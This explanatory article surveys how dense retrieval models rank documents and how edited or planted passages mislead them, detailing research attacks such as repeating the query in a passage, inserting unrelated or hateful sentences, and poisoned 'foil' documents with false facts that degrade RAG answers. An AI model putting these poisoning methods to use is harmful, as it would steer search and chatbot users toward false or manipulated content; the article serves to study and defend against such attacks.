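# Why dense retrieval models can be misled by edited documents, and why their relevance decisions are hard to explain

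## What does a dense retriever compute, and when has a document been manipulated?

Dense retrieval searches text by meaning instead of by shared words. A neural network, called a dense retriever, turns the query and every document in the collection into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The vector for a text is called its embedding. The search returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Dense retrievers are now used in web search, question answering and chatbots that look things up before they reply.

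Dense retrieval models have two weaknesses. First, someone can edit a document, or plant a new one, so that it ranks higher without being more useful to the searcher. Second, nobody can tell from the score that determines the ranking which part of the document mattered. *Unsupervised dense retrieval with conterfactual contrastive learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes to address both by making the model more sensitive to the passages that make a document relevant. Whether the two weaknesses share a cause depends on what the model computes and what it is trained to do.

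### Two stages of search

Most large search systems work in two stages. The retriever searches the whole collection and picks a short list. A reranker, a slower model that reads the query and a candidate document together, then orders the short list. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) searched 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each and gave 20 to 100 as the usual size of the short list. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* that a document that misses the short list cannot rank highly in the final results. Anyone who wants to promote a page therefore has to get the retriever to select it first.

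In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from the documents that a retriever fetches. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) lists Google's AI Overviews and the code editor Cursor among the products that do this. In these systems, a planted passage can shape an answer even if nobody looks at the search results.

The older tool for the first stage is BM25, a formula that adds up weighted counts of the query's words in a document. Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25* gives the standard form:

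$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N}{df_t}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,tf_{t,d}}{k_1\left((1-b)+b\,L_d/L_{ave}\right)+tf_{t,d}}$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ in the query. $N$ is the number of documents and $df_t$ is the number that contain $t$, so rare words weigh more than common ones. $tf_{t,d}$ is how often the word occurs in the document, $L_d$ is the document's length, and $L_{ave}$ is the average length. The constant $k_1$ is usually between 1.2 and 2, and $b$ is usually 0.75. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. With $k_1=1.2$ and a document of average length, one occurrence multiplies the word's weight by 1 and ten occurrences by 1.96, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.2.

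A major limitation of BM25 is that a query word adds nothing to a document's score unless it occurs in the document. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron". BM25 gives no credit for the link between "bad guy" and "villain", but a dense retriever can, because it may place the two phrases near each other. On questions that people had typed into Google, Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever, DPR, put a passage with the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, by 68.8% to 63.2%. SQuAD's annotators wrote each question while looking at the passage, so they reused its words.

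Word matching can still outperform dense retrieval. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) compared BM25 with eight dense retrievers. The best of these were far ahead on average, but BM25 beat all eight on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments on debatable questions.

### From text to score

The software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, drops any beyond a set limit, and looks up a starting vector for each remaining token. A transformer encoder then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector using information from the other tokens. As a result, the word "bank" gets a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan".

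At this point the model holds one vector per token and has to reduce them to one for the whole text. This step is pooling. DPR uses two copies of BERT, an early transformer, one for questions and one for passages. Each puts a special marker at the start of the text, and DPR keeps the marker's final vector, 768 numbers long, and discards the rest. Other retrievers average the vectors of all the tokens. Many recent ones start from large language models, in which a token takes in information only from the tokens before it. The last token is then the only one with access to the whole text, so these retrievers usually keep its vector. The models that Li and colleagues tested show the range:

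| Retriever | Released | Parameters | Length of embedding | Pooling | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 2022 | 110 million | 768 | average | dot product |
| BGE-M3 | 2024 | 561 million | 1,024 | start marker | cosine |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 2025 | 8 billion | 4,096 | last token | cosine |
| ReasonIR | 2025 | 8 billion | 4,096 | average | cosine |

Whatever the pooling, a query of five words and a document of five thousand come out as lists of the same length.

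The relevance score is the similarity of the two lists. The dot product multiplies them number by number and adds up the results:

$$q\cdot d=\sum_i q_i d_i=\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert\cos\theta$$

Here $\lVert q\rVert$ and $\lVert d\rVert$ are the lengths of the vectors (their L2 norms) and $\theta$ is the angle between them. Cosine similarity, which the retriever in *Dialog Inpainting* (2022) uses, divides the dot product by both lengths, leaving only $\cos\theta$. The two measures can rank documents differently. For example, if the query vector is (1, 2), document A at (2, 4) points in the same direction and has a cosine of 1, while document B at (6, 3) has a cosine of 0.8. But B's vector is longer, which gives it a dot product of 12, compared with 10 for A. A retriever that ranks by dot product therefore puts B first. An attacker who can lengthen a document's vector can use this to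 raise its rank, but lengthening a vector without changing its direction has no effect on cosine similarity.

The system encodes the query and the document separately and combines them only in this last multiplication. Karpukhin and colleagues chose this design, a dual encoder, for speed, because the system can compute and store every document's vector in advance. When a query arrives, the system only has to encode the query and find the stored vectors nearest to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes common shortcuts for searching very large collections: grouping the vectors into clusters and searching only those near the query, following links in a graph that connects neighbouring vectors, and compressing the vectors to save memory.

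A dense retriever is fast because it encodes each document before any query arrives. The same vector therefore has to serve every question the document might answer, and it cannot emphasize the sentence a particular query needs. A reranker can compare each word of the query with each word of the document, which is why Liu and colleagues describe its matching as fine-grained and the retriever's as coarse-grained.

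### What the training rewards

An untrained encoder puts texts in places that are of little use for search. Training moves them, with examples that each consist of a query $q$, a document $d^+$ that somebody has labelled relevant (the positive), and several documents $d^-$ that stand in for irrelevant ones (the negatives). The usual contrastive loss for one query is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{d^-}e^{s(q,d^-)/\tau}}$$

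where $s$ is the relevance score and $\tau$, the temperature, is a constant that sets how strongly differences in score count. DPR's version has no temperature, which amounts to $\tau=1$. The fraction is the positive's share of the total. Suppose the positive scores 5 and two negatives score 3 and 1. The share is then 0.87 and the loss 0.14. If the positive drops to 3, level with the better negative, the share falls to 0.47 and the loss rises to 0.76. Adding ten points to all three scores changes nothing, because the loss depends only on the gaps between them. A relevance score therefore has no meaning by itself. It only places a document above or below others for the same query.

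Karpukhin and colleagues obtained negatives without extra labelling. They trained on batches of 128 questions and used each question's positive passage as a negative for the other 127. They also added one hard negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranked high but that lacked the answer. They assumed that every unlabelled passage was irrelevant, but some of those passages do answer the question. *Mitigating the Impact of False Negatives in Dense Retrieval* (2024) addresses the harm these false negatives do to training.

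The formula does not specify why the positive is relevant. A model can lower the loss by using any feature that separates positives from the sampled negatives, whether it is the answer itself, a shared name or a habit of style. The labels do not identify the reason either. Chen and colleagues note that in MS MARCO, a large set of real queries from Microsoft's search engine Bing, a document counts as relevant if at least one passage in it is. The loss is computed on the document as a whole. For three of DPR's five datasets, the positive was the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer, so those positives tend to share words with the question.

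Hard negatives, by contrast, discourage the model from relying only on matching words, because they share most of the question's words but lack the answer. How much this helps depends on which negatives the trainers sample. They draw them from ordinary text, and the loss doesn't directly limit the score of a document unlike anything in the sample, such as a string of odd fragments written so that its embedding is close to a particular query's.

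### Relevance and the relevance score

A search query is a user's attempt to put an information need into words. *Information retrieval system evaluation*, a Stanford NLP textbook chapter, defines relevance by that need. In its example, a person wants to know whether red wine lowers the risk of heart attacks more than white wine does. A document is relevant if it addresses that question, and a page can contain "wine", "red", "white", "heart" and "attack" without addressing it. Similarly, someone who types "python" may want information about the snake or the programming language. The retriever receives the same word in both cases and returns the same scores, though the relevant documents differ.

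Relevance, then, is a relation between a document and a need, while the relevance score is a number that a model computes from two texts. An adversarial modification exploits the gap between them. Write $r(n,d)$ for the relevance of document $d$ to the need $n$ behind the query. A change from $d$ to $d'$ is adversarial if whoever makes it aims for

$$s(q,d')>s(q,d)\quad\text{while}\quad r(n,d')\le r(n,d)$$

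An invented example shows the difference. The query is "when does the Alder Street library close on Sundays", and the document reads: "The Alder Street library has two reading rooms and a large collection of local maps." One editor adds: "On Sundays it is open from ten until four." The document now answers the query, so any rise in its score is deserved. Another editor instead adds: "Visitors often ask when the Alder Street library closes on Sundays." This sentence repeats more of the query but doesn't answer it. BM25 would score the second version higher. A dense retriever might score either version higher, because its training loss doesn't guarantee that the one with the answer will win.

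A document can be relevant in this sense and still be inaccurate. If the first editor had given the wrong hours, the document would still address the need, and its high score would not be a retrieval error. This is a problem for a RAG system because a planted falsehood that plainly answers the question can rank well without any trick.

Experiments seldom have people to judge the relevance of thousands of edited documents, so they use a substitute. In their survey of the field, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, write the attacker's goal as

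$$\max_p\;\bigl(K-\pi_f(q,d\oplus p)+\lambda\,\text{Sim}(d,d\oplus p)\bigr)$$

where $d\oplus p$ is the document after the change $p$, $\pi_f$ is the rank it receives from the model $f$, $K$ is the length of the list that matters, and $\text{Sim}$ measures how close the new text is to the old. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between a high rank and a faithful text. If the text still means what it meant, the reasoning goes, its relevance cannot have risen. This is a rough guide. The sentence with the opening hours leaves most of the library page untouched and yet turns a useless document into a useful one, so a high similarity does not prove that relevance stood still.

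The idea is older than neural search. In 2005, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's *Web Spam Taxonomy* defined spamming as any action intended to boost a page's ranking without improving its true value. Search engines at the time used word counts, so spammers repeated a few profitable terms, added whole dictionaries to a page to match rare queries, or inserted phrases like "cheap travel" and "hotel rooms" into copied articles. Search engines began detecting such pages. As neural models took over ranking, researchers turned to changes that a reader would hardly notice, such as swapping a few words for synonyms, and then to whole passages written using the model's gradients. But when Liu and colleagues tried attacks designed for rerankers on a dense retriever, the older method of keyword stuffing worked better.

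### What an attacker can change, see and aim at

The mildest assumption about an attacker is that they control one existing document and can make small edits to it. In Liu and colleagues' attack task, the document starts outside the top $K$ for a query, and the attacker must move it inside by replacing a limited number of words with words that resemble them. A stronger assumption is that the attacker can add documents. This is called corpus poisoning, and unlike the poisoning of training data, it does not change the model. The attacker can add only a limited number of passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif give the example of one planted passage per 100,000 genuine ones, or 88 in MS MARCO's collection of 8.8 million. They assume the attacker cannot read the rest of the collection, which is reasonable for sources such as Wikipedia that change all the time. Wikipedia, Reddit and open-source documentation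 all accept text from strangers, so an attacker could plausibly add passages.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how changing each word would affect the score. A black-box attacker sees only the model's output, and commonly trains a surrogate model to imitate the original. To do this, the attacker sends many queries, treats the first few results of each as positives and the later ones as negatives, and trains the surrogate on them with a contrastive loss. The attacker then attacks the surrogate, hoping the attack will also work on the original. Li and colleagues also test a cruder method, direct transfer, in which the attacker writes passages against one retriever and plants them in a collection that a different retriever searches.

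Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that attackers often have white-box access, because so many systems run on published models. Seven of the ten best retrievers at the time of their study had open weights, and one small model, MiniLM-L6, had passed 300 million downloads by February 2025. Anyone who learns that a product uses a published model can download a copy and practise attacks on it. If a company keeps its retriever private, black-box results are a better guide to its risk.

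The last difference is in which queries the attacker targets. Many experiments let the attacker target a single query whose exact wording is known, which makes the attack easier than it would be in practice. A seller of diabetes drugs cares about everyone who asks about diabetes, however they word the question. *Robust Information Retrieval*, a conference tutorial by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), uses such a group of queries to illustrate attacks on a topic. Ben-Tov and Sharif focus mainly on this kind of attack. They give the attacker a sample of queries about, say, Harry Potter, and test the attack on other queries about the same subject. The hardest task is to target every query at once, from politics to finance, with only a sample to learn from.

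A success rate is hard to interpret without these three facts. The same retriever can be fooled often by a white-box attack on one known query, but rarely by a passage that was crafted against a different model and has to work for all queries.

### How experiments measure success

The attack success rate at $k$ is the share of queries for which a manipulated document appears in the top $k$ results. Li and colleagues use $k=20$ and count an attack on a query as successful if at least one planted document appears in those results. Ben-Tov and Sharif call the same quantity appeared@k. The survey by Liu and colleagues uses "attack success rate" without a $k$ for a weaker measure, the share of target documents that rise in the ranking at all. By that measure, a document that climbs from rank 900 to rank 850 counts as a success, though it would not at $k=20$.

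Two further measures record how far a document moves. The average boost is the mean number of places gained. The normalised ranking shift divides the gain by the starting rank:

$$\text{NRS}=\frac{\Pi_d-\Pi_{d^{adv}}}{\Pi_d}\times 100\%$$

with $\Pi_d$ the rank before the attack and $\Pi_{d^{adv}}$ the rank after it. A climb from 1,000 to 100 and a climb from 20 to 2 both score 90%, although the boosts are 900 places and 18. Only the second brings the document to where people look, so neither measure can replace the success rate at a small $k$.

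Because gibberish is easy to filter out, many experiments also test whether the edited text passes as natural, using spam detectors, grammar checkers, human judges, or perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a language model. An attack can raise a document's rank and still fail these tests.

An explanation of a ranking identifies the parts of the query and the document that produced the score. It is correct if changing those parts changes the score as the explanation predicts, and changing the other parts has no effect. BM25 nearly provides such an explanation because its score is a sum of word weights, but a dense retriever's score is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products of vector components, none of which belongs to a particular word.

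## Which surface features raise a document's score when the answer is missing?

Experimenters can test what raises a relevance score by writing two versions of a document that differ in one respect and seeing which one the retriever scores higher. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used such pairs in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* to study surface features. These are properties of a text, such as its length or how often it repeats a name, that have little to do with whether it answers the query.

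The features were chosen after 60 retrieval errors were examined with heat maps that divide a score among the words. Long documents played a part in 33 of the errors, a missing answer in 19, and a failure to match different forms of a name in 11. Repetition played a part in six and position in two.

### Building the pairs

The documents come from Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia texts in which annotators have marked individual facts. Each fact has a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, for example Albert Einstein, "educated at" and the University of Zurich. A template turns the head and the relation into a question ("Where was Albert Einstein educated?"), and the tail is the answer. Fayyaz and colleagues kept only questions for which a single sentence in the document contains both entities. They call this the evidence sentence, and removing or moving it does the same to the answer.

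The other sentences in the document either mention the head without the tail or mention neither. Fayyaz and colleagues built their test documents from these parts. To study length, for instance, they compared the evidence sentence alone with the evidence sentence followed by sentences that mention neither entity. Each test has 250 queries, each with one pair of documents.

For each pair they subtracted the second document's relevance score from the first's. They then ran a paired t-test, which compares the average difference with its spread:

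$$t=\frac{\bar{\delta}}{\sigma_\delta/\sqrt{n}},\qquad \delta=s(q,D_1)-s(q,D_2)$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average difference, $\sigma_\delta$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of pairs. With 250 pairs, a $t$ above 1.97 or below −1.97 is significant at the usual 5% level. A $t$ of about 16 means the average difference equals one standard deviation. The statistic measures how consistently a feature raises the score, but not how many places a document would climb in a real ranking.

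### Position

All six retrievers in the main experiments gave higher scores, on average, to documents with the answer near the beginning. This bias was strongest in Dragon-RoBERTa and in the version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO. In one example, two documents contain the same entries about people who share a given name, including Wonyong Sung, a South Korean professor. For the question "Which country is Wonyong Sung a citizen of?", the document that lists the professor first scores higher than the one that lists the professor last.

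These are fairly small, older models. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PosIR*, tested ten embedding models, including the recent Qwen3-Embedding family. They had a language model write questions about a specific stretch of each document, and grouped the documents by length so that a long document's general difficulty would not look like a position effect. They then measured ranking quality separately for answers in each twentieth of the document. Their measure was nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. To summarise the differences they used a position sensitivity index:

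$$\text{PSI}=1-\frac{\text{lowest score}}{\text{highest score}}$$

An index of 0 means the answer's position makes no difference. Across the ten models, the index averaged 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens and 0.41 for the longest, of up to 2,048 tokens. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, it rose from 0.12 to 0.34. The index compares the best of twenty averages with the worst, so chance variation keeps it above 0 even for an unbiased model. The low values for short documents may therefore reflect little real bias.

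Most of the models did best when the answer came early, but NV-Embed-v2 did best when it came late. Its index reached 0.81 on the longest documents. An attacker who puts a message at the top of a page therefore cannot count on the same advantage with every retriever.

### Length

A single sentence saying that the episode belongs to *The Simpsons* answers the question "What series is Lost Verizon part of?" Fayyaz and colleagues compared that sentence alone with the same sentence followed by the air date and plot. All the retrievers scored the short version higher on average. Some preference for short documents is reasonable, since a searcher may well want the answer without the plot, but it becomes a problem when the short document doesn't contain the answer.

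In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) reran the tests of position, length, name matching and repetition with 200 pairs each. They used five of the same retrievers and ColBERTv2, which stores a vector for every token. Of the 24 combinations of retriever and bias, 21 were statistically significant. The preference for short documents was the strongest bias, with an average $t$ of 15.6, compared with 5.3 for position and 5.2 for repetition.

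The effect of length looks milder in an ordinary collection. *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (2026) reports that the irrelevant passages Qwen3-Embedding-4B retrieved were close in average length to the relevant ones, so the model was not filling its results with very short texts. Jina-embeddings-v4, which stores many vectors per passage, retrieved irrelevant passages that were much longer than the relevant ones. These results are compatible with the controlled test, because ordinary collections seldom contain the same evidence sentence both with and without its surroundings. But they suggest that the test exaggerates how much length matters in everyday search.

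### Names and repetition

A document can score higher because it uses the same name for an entity as the query does. Fayyaz and colleagues replaced every mention of the head entity with either its shortest or its longest name. When the query used the short name, all six retrievers gave higher scores to documents that also used it, with $t$ between 13.3 and 17.2. For the query "When was Seyhun born?", for example, a biography that called the architect "Seyhun" scored higher than the same biography with "Houshang Seyhoun". An exact match is some evidence that two texts concern the same person, so a perfect retriever might also show a small preference. An attacker can still exploit the preference easily by copying a name from a likely query.

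Repeating the head entity's name also raises a document's score. In the test, each document had the evidence sentence and two more sentences. Both extra sentences named the head entity in one version, and neither did in the other. For "Where was James Paul Maher born?", both documents gave his birthplace. The higher-scoring one went on to say that "James Paul Maher" was a US Representative and that "Maher" was elected as a Democrat. The other described his work as a hatter and called him "he".

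Fayyaz and colleagues also grouped documents by length and by how often they mentioned the head entity. At a similar length, documents with more mentions scored higher on average, and with a similar number of mentions, longer documents scored lower. BM25 has the same two tendencies.

### The answer itself

A retriever should score a document higher if it contains the answer. To test this, Fayyaz and colleagues replaced the sentence containing the answer with another sentence about the same subject. For the question "What is the sister city of Leonessa?", the first sentence of one document was about Leonessa being twinned with Gonesse in France, and the first sentence of the other was about where Leonessa is in Italy. The documents were otherwise identical. Including the answer raised scores most for the two Dragon models. Contriever, which was trained on unlabelled text, scored the documents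 without the answer higher on average. This comparison is less controlled than the others because the two opening sentences also differ in wording and length.

For most of the retrievers, several surface features had a larger effect than the answer. But Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) found in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* that a strong response to the answer can also be a weakness. They asked questions such as "What is the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy?" and compared "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" with "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". For each of eight retrievers, they used 1,000 such pairs in which the language model inside the retriever gave the standard answer, here India, a higher probability than the alternative. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the passage with the standard answer higher in 94.6% of pairs, and DPR did so in 62.5%.

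A passage that merely mentions the standard answer can outrank one that addresses the question. In the second test, the passage with the standard answer did not address the question. For a question about citizenship, for example, that passage was "Mukul Roy died in India", and the competing passage was "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria", which is on topic but gives the wrong country. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the passage with the standard answer higher in 65.0% of pairs, compared with 46.1% for the 4-billion-parameter version and 36.6% for DPR.

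Avigad and colleagues selected the pairs by what the language model already favoured, so the 65.0% is not an estimate for ordinary queries. The rate also depended heavily on the type of question. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, it ranged from 0% for questions about diplomatic relations to 100% for questions about what kind of thing something is. The passages were single sentences made from templates. On QAMPARI, which has natural questions with several correct answers, all the retrievers tended to score evidence for the answer the model already favoured above evidence for other correct answers. A document with a new or little-known answer is therefore at a disadvantage even if it is accurate.

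### When a document without the answer has every advantage

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the surface features in one test. For the question "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", they wrote a short document that gives the game's name twice and then says that the game received mixed reviews. This document, which they call the foil, does not name the publisher. The competing document says that Ubisoft published the game, but the same four sentences about a town in Nigeria appear both before and after that statement.

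| Retriever | Share of pairs in which the document with the answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.4% |
| RetroMAE | 0.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.8% |
| Dragon-RoBERTa | 0.8% |
| Dragon+ | 1.2% |
| COCO-DR | 2.4% |
| ColBERTv2 | 7.6% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% |

Contriever got one pair out of 250 right (0.4%), while ReasonIR-8B, which is about seventy times its size, got 20 right. Choosing at random would have given 50%.

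The test heavily favours the foil. The document with the answer is longer, puts the answer in the middle, names the game only once and is mostly about something else. Few people would write such a page, and many search systems split long pages into passages before encoding them. BM25 would probably choose the foil too, because the foil repeats the game's name in a short text and neither document contains the word "publisher". The percentages show that surface features together can outweigh the answer, and that an attacker can easily write a document that has all of them. They don't measure how often a retriever misses an answer in normal use. The test also can't show which feature had the largest effect, because all of them changed at once.

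Rewording the query helps less than the separate tests suggest. When Goyal and colleagues had a language model rewrite the queries, the average size of $t$ across the four separate biases fell from 8.7 to 4.0. But in the test with the foil, the share of correct choices stayed at 0.0% for RetroMAE and 0.8% for Contriever, and rose only from 2.0% to 3.6% for COCO-DR. They attribute the drop in $t$ to more variable score differences, which lower $t$ even if the retriever still depends on the same features. The correlation of scores with the answer's position and with repetition went up after rewriting.

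The HyDE method worked better for one retriever. A language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the question, and the system searches with that passage's embedding instead of the query's. This raised COCO-DR's share of correct choices to 20.0%, but RetroMAE's only to 2.8%. The best result, 26.0% for COCO-DR, came after Goyal and colleagues further trained the language model on the original document for each pair. A real system could not do this before finding the source document.

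### The effect on a chatbot's answer

To measure the effect on a RAG system, Fayyaz and colleagues gave two language models from 2024 the same questions with different documents. They also made a poisoned version of the foil by adding a false evidence sentence, which in the example says that Electronic Arts published the game.

| Document given to the language model | GPT-4o mini: correct answers | GPT-4o: correct answers |
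|---|---|---|
| Document with the answer | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| No document | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Foil | 44.0% | 62.8% |
| Poisoned foil | 32.0% | 30.8% |

With the poisoned foil, GPT-4o's accuracy was 34 percentage points lower than with no document. The plain foil did little harm, because GPT-4o could often answer from its training. The loss is larger when measured against the 93.6% accuracy it reached with the right document.

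Five of the six main retrievers scored the poisoned foil above the document with the true answer in every pair, and the sixth, Contriever, did so in 98.8% of pairs. The poisoned foil is false but still relevant, because it addresses the question. The retrievers' error was that eight unrelated sentences and a few repetitions of a name determined which of two direct answers ranked first.

These figures are for a language model that receives a single document. Many RAG systems give the model several, and a correct document among them might reduce a foil's effect. But an attacker could plant several foils and fill the list with them.

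### Attacks without any optimisation

The foil competed with one specially padded document, but a passage planted in a real collection has to compete with millions. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested planted passages in the MS MARCO collection, using queries from two years of a public evaluation of search systems. Their attacker copies text into a passage and adds the passage to the collection, without needing access to the model or a surrogate.

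One attack puts the query at the beginning of a random MS MARCO passage, once, twice or three times. Another puts it at the beginning of a meaningless passage of scrambled words. The table gives the attack success rate at 5.

| Retriever | Random passage, query once | Twice | Three times | Scrambled words, query once | Three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 1.6% | 28.5% | 42.9% | 9.5% | 74.6% |
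| BGE-large | 1.4% | 19.6% | 34.0% | 18.6% | 73.4% |
| E5, before fine-tuning | 18.4% | 28.7% | 37.5% | 43.1% | 72.2% |
| E5, fine-tuned | 0.0% | 31.3% | 46.8% | 5.6% | 53.4% |
| Arctic-base | 4.3% | 34.8% | 42.5% | 8.5% | 63.3% |

Adding one copy of the query to a random passage seldom worked, except against E5 before fine-tuning. Adding three copies worked in about a third to a half of trials. BGE-large was not clearly safer than the smaller BGE-base. With three copies in scrambled text, the planted passage ranked first in 22.7% to 47.8% of trials, depending on the model.

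Scrambled passages with the query inserted misled all five retrievers more than real passages did. Tamber and Lin suggest that this is because a coherent passage has its own subject, which competes with the inserted query, while scrambled words have none. They did not test this explanation.

An attacker often doesn't know the exact query. When Tamber and Lin inserted only the query's main words, repeated three times, at the start of a random passage, the success rate at 5 fell to between 13.2% and 31.8%. Readers can also easily notice repeated words, and Tamber and Lin tried training classifiers to detect them.

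### Hiding unrelated text in a relevant passage

Tamber and Lin's other attack adds unrelated text to a relevant passage. They took the passage that each retriever ranked first for a query, inserted a random sentence from elsewhere in MS MARCO, and added the altered copy to the collection. The attacker wants readers to see the inserted sentence. This can work even if the copy scores below the original, as long as it stays near the top of the list.

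| Retriever | In top five: sentence at start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 34.2% | 48.9% | 59.6% |
| BGE-large | 56.3% | 68.9% | 76.3% |
| E5, before fine-tuning | 33.2% | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| E5, fine-tuned | 66.4% | 73.6% | 83.7% |
| Arctic-base | 56.1% | 77.7% | 83.9% |

For all five retrievers, adding an unrelated sentence at the end of a passage lowered its rank less than adding one at the start. The position bias is a likely reason, because the opening counts most towards the embedding and an unrelated first sentence pushes the relevant text back. Passages in MS MARCO average about 58 words, so truncation does not explain the difference.

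Zeng and colleagues found little position bias in short documents, but even a small effect can matter here because the altered copy competes with its original and with other passages on the same subject, whose scores may be very close. Copies of the query showed the reverse pattern, as the same explanation predicts, and usually helped a planted passage most when they came first. E5 before fine-tuning was an exception. With that model, a random passage with the query at the end reached the top five in 37.3% of trials, about twice as often as one with the query at the start.

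In some trials, the unrelated sentence raised the passage's score. The retriever already ranked the clean passage first, so an altered copy could take first place only by outscoring it. With the sentence at the end, this happened in 6.8% of trials for BGE-base and 23.1% for the fine-tuned E5. A second unrelated sentence made the attack less effective. With both at the start, BGE-base's success rate at 5 fell from 34.2% to 16.1%.

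An attacker can generate a passage instead of first finding the top-ranked one. Tamber and Lin also had GPT-4o write passages that answered the query, then put an unrelated sentence at the beginning. With generated passages of about 100 words, Arctic-base ranked the planted passage first in 36.1% of trials, compared with 8.9% for altered passages from the collection. The gap may be partly due to the test itself, because a generated passage has no clean original in the collection to outrank. Hateful sentences worked at least as well against the retrievers as ordinary ones of similar length, and the usual training loss doesn't penalise offensive text.

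In Tamber and Lin's tests, the 2024 versions of language models that judge relevance had a different weakness. GPT-4o almost never accepted a random passage with the query inserted, but it gave one of the top two relevance grades to 97.9% of relevant passages that began with an unrelated sentence. Llama 3.1 gave those grades to 59.5% of them. These passages still answered the query, so a high grade is not always wrong.

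### Proposed causes and the evidence for them

Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the preference for short documents comes from compression. With only one vector per document, unrelated sentences dilute the part that matters. A simplified case with average pooling shows the size of the effect. Suppose each sentence contributes one vector of length 1, and the evidence sentence has a cosine of 0.8 with the query. Add $m$ unrelated sentences whose vectors are at right angles to the query, to the evidence and to each other. The cosine between the query and the average is then

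$$\cos\theta=\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{m+1}}$$

With eight unrelated sentences, it drops from 0.8 to 0.27. In a real transformer, the sentences influence one another before pooling, so the actual drop may be smaller or larger.

Fayyaz and colleagues did not test the compression explanation. The weaker results with two inserted sentences fit it, but other results show that compression cannot be the full explanation. ColBERTv2 keeps a vector for each token and still scored the foil higher in more than 92% of pairs. Repeated queries also misled rerankers, which do not compress the document into one stored vector. When Tamber and Lin put three copies of the query at the start of a random passage, the reranker MonoT5-base ranked that passage in the top five of about 100 candidates in 61.2% of trials.

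Length may also affect an embedding apart from dilution. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports an experiment with 20,000 online comments, each cut to between 10 and 150 words. Longer versions of the same comments were more alike, with a measure of their overall similarity under a BGE model rising from 0.45 at 10 words to 0.61 at 150. Texts of different lengths thus tend to occupy different regions of the embedding space, and a short query might lie closer to short documents for that reason alone. But the experiment compared comments only with each other, not with queries, so the effect on retrieval remains a guess.

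In MS MARCO, the relevant text tends to come early in the document, so a retriever could lower its training loss by giving more weight to openings. To test whether training data causes position bias, Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained eight language models as retrievers, each on four different sets of about 41,000 examples. The answer was always at the beginning of the document in one set, in the middle in another and at the end in a third. The fourth set mixed the positions evenly. The document lengths and training settings stayed the same.

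All eight models favored answers in the part of the passage where answers had appeared during training. When the answer came early in the passage, a small Qwen3 model scored 0.672 on nDCG@10 after training on early answers, but only 0.415 after training on late ones. When the answer came late, it scored 0.407 after training on early answers and 0.702 after training on late ones. Training on mixed positions reduced the model's position sensitivity index to 0.068, compared with 0.409 after training on late answers. Yu and colleagues also trained one of the models with four pooling methods, and the bias matched the training data each time.

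A language model wrote the training questions, and Yu and colleagues left out hard negatives, which many commercial retrievers use. Some of the models also kept traces of their position preferences from before retrieval training. Even so, changing only the location of the answers reversed the bias, which is much stronger evidence than comparing finished models that differ in many ways.

Mixed training gave lower scores than training on early answers when Yu and colleagues tested the retrievers on three collections from BEIR, a widely used benchmark. Averaged over the eight models, nDCG@10 was 0.345 with mixed training and 0.393 with training on early answers. Two of the three collections have most of their evidence near the beginning of documents, so a retriever that favours openings scores higher on them. A developer who chose a training method by average score would therefore get the more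 biased retriever.

Word overlap could be a similar shortcut, since the positives in some training sets share many words with the query. But none of these experiments varied only the amount of overlap in the training data. Fine-tuning E5 on labelled data made it more resistant to one copy of the query in a random passage, but less resistant to three.

The preference for expected answers probably begins before retrieval training. Avigad and colleagues measured how strongly each language model favoured each standard answer before it was trained as a retriever. These measurements correlated positively with the finished retriever's preferences for all eight models. The evidence is correlational because they did not change what the language models had learned and then train them again. If the preference does come from this earlier training, balanced retrieval data alone may not remove it.

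## How far can a few changed words move a document?

A page that opens with three copies of a query looks like spam to readers. A more careful attacker changes only the few words that most affect the page's embedding. An attacker without the model's weights has to infer these words from the rankings the system returns.

### The first attack on a dense retriever

In 2023, Liu and colleagues published the first attack of this kind on dense retrievers; earlier ones had targeted rerankers. They tested their method, MCARA, on coCondenser, a 2022 retriever far smaller than today's leading embedding models, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. A reranker called PROP reordered coCondenser's candidates, and the attacker could see only the final list.

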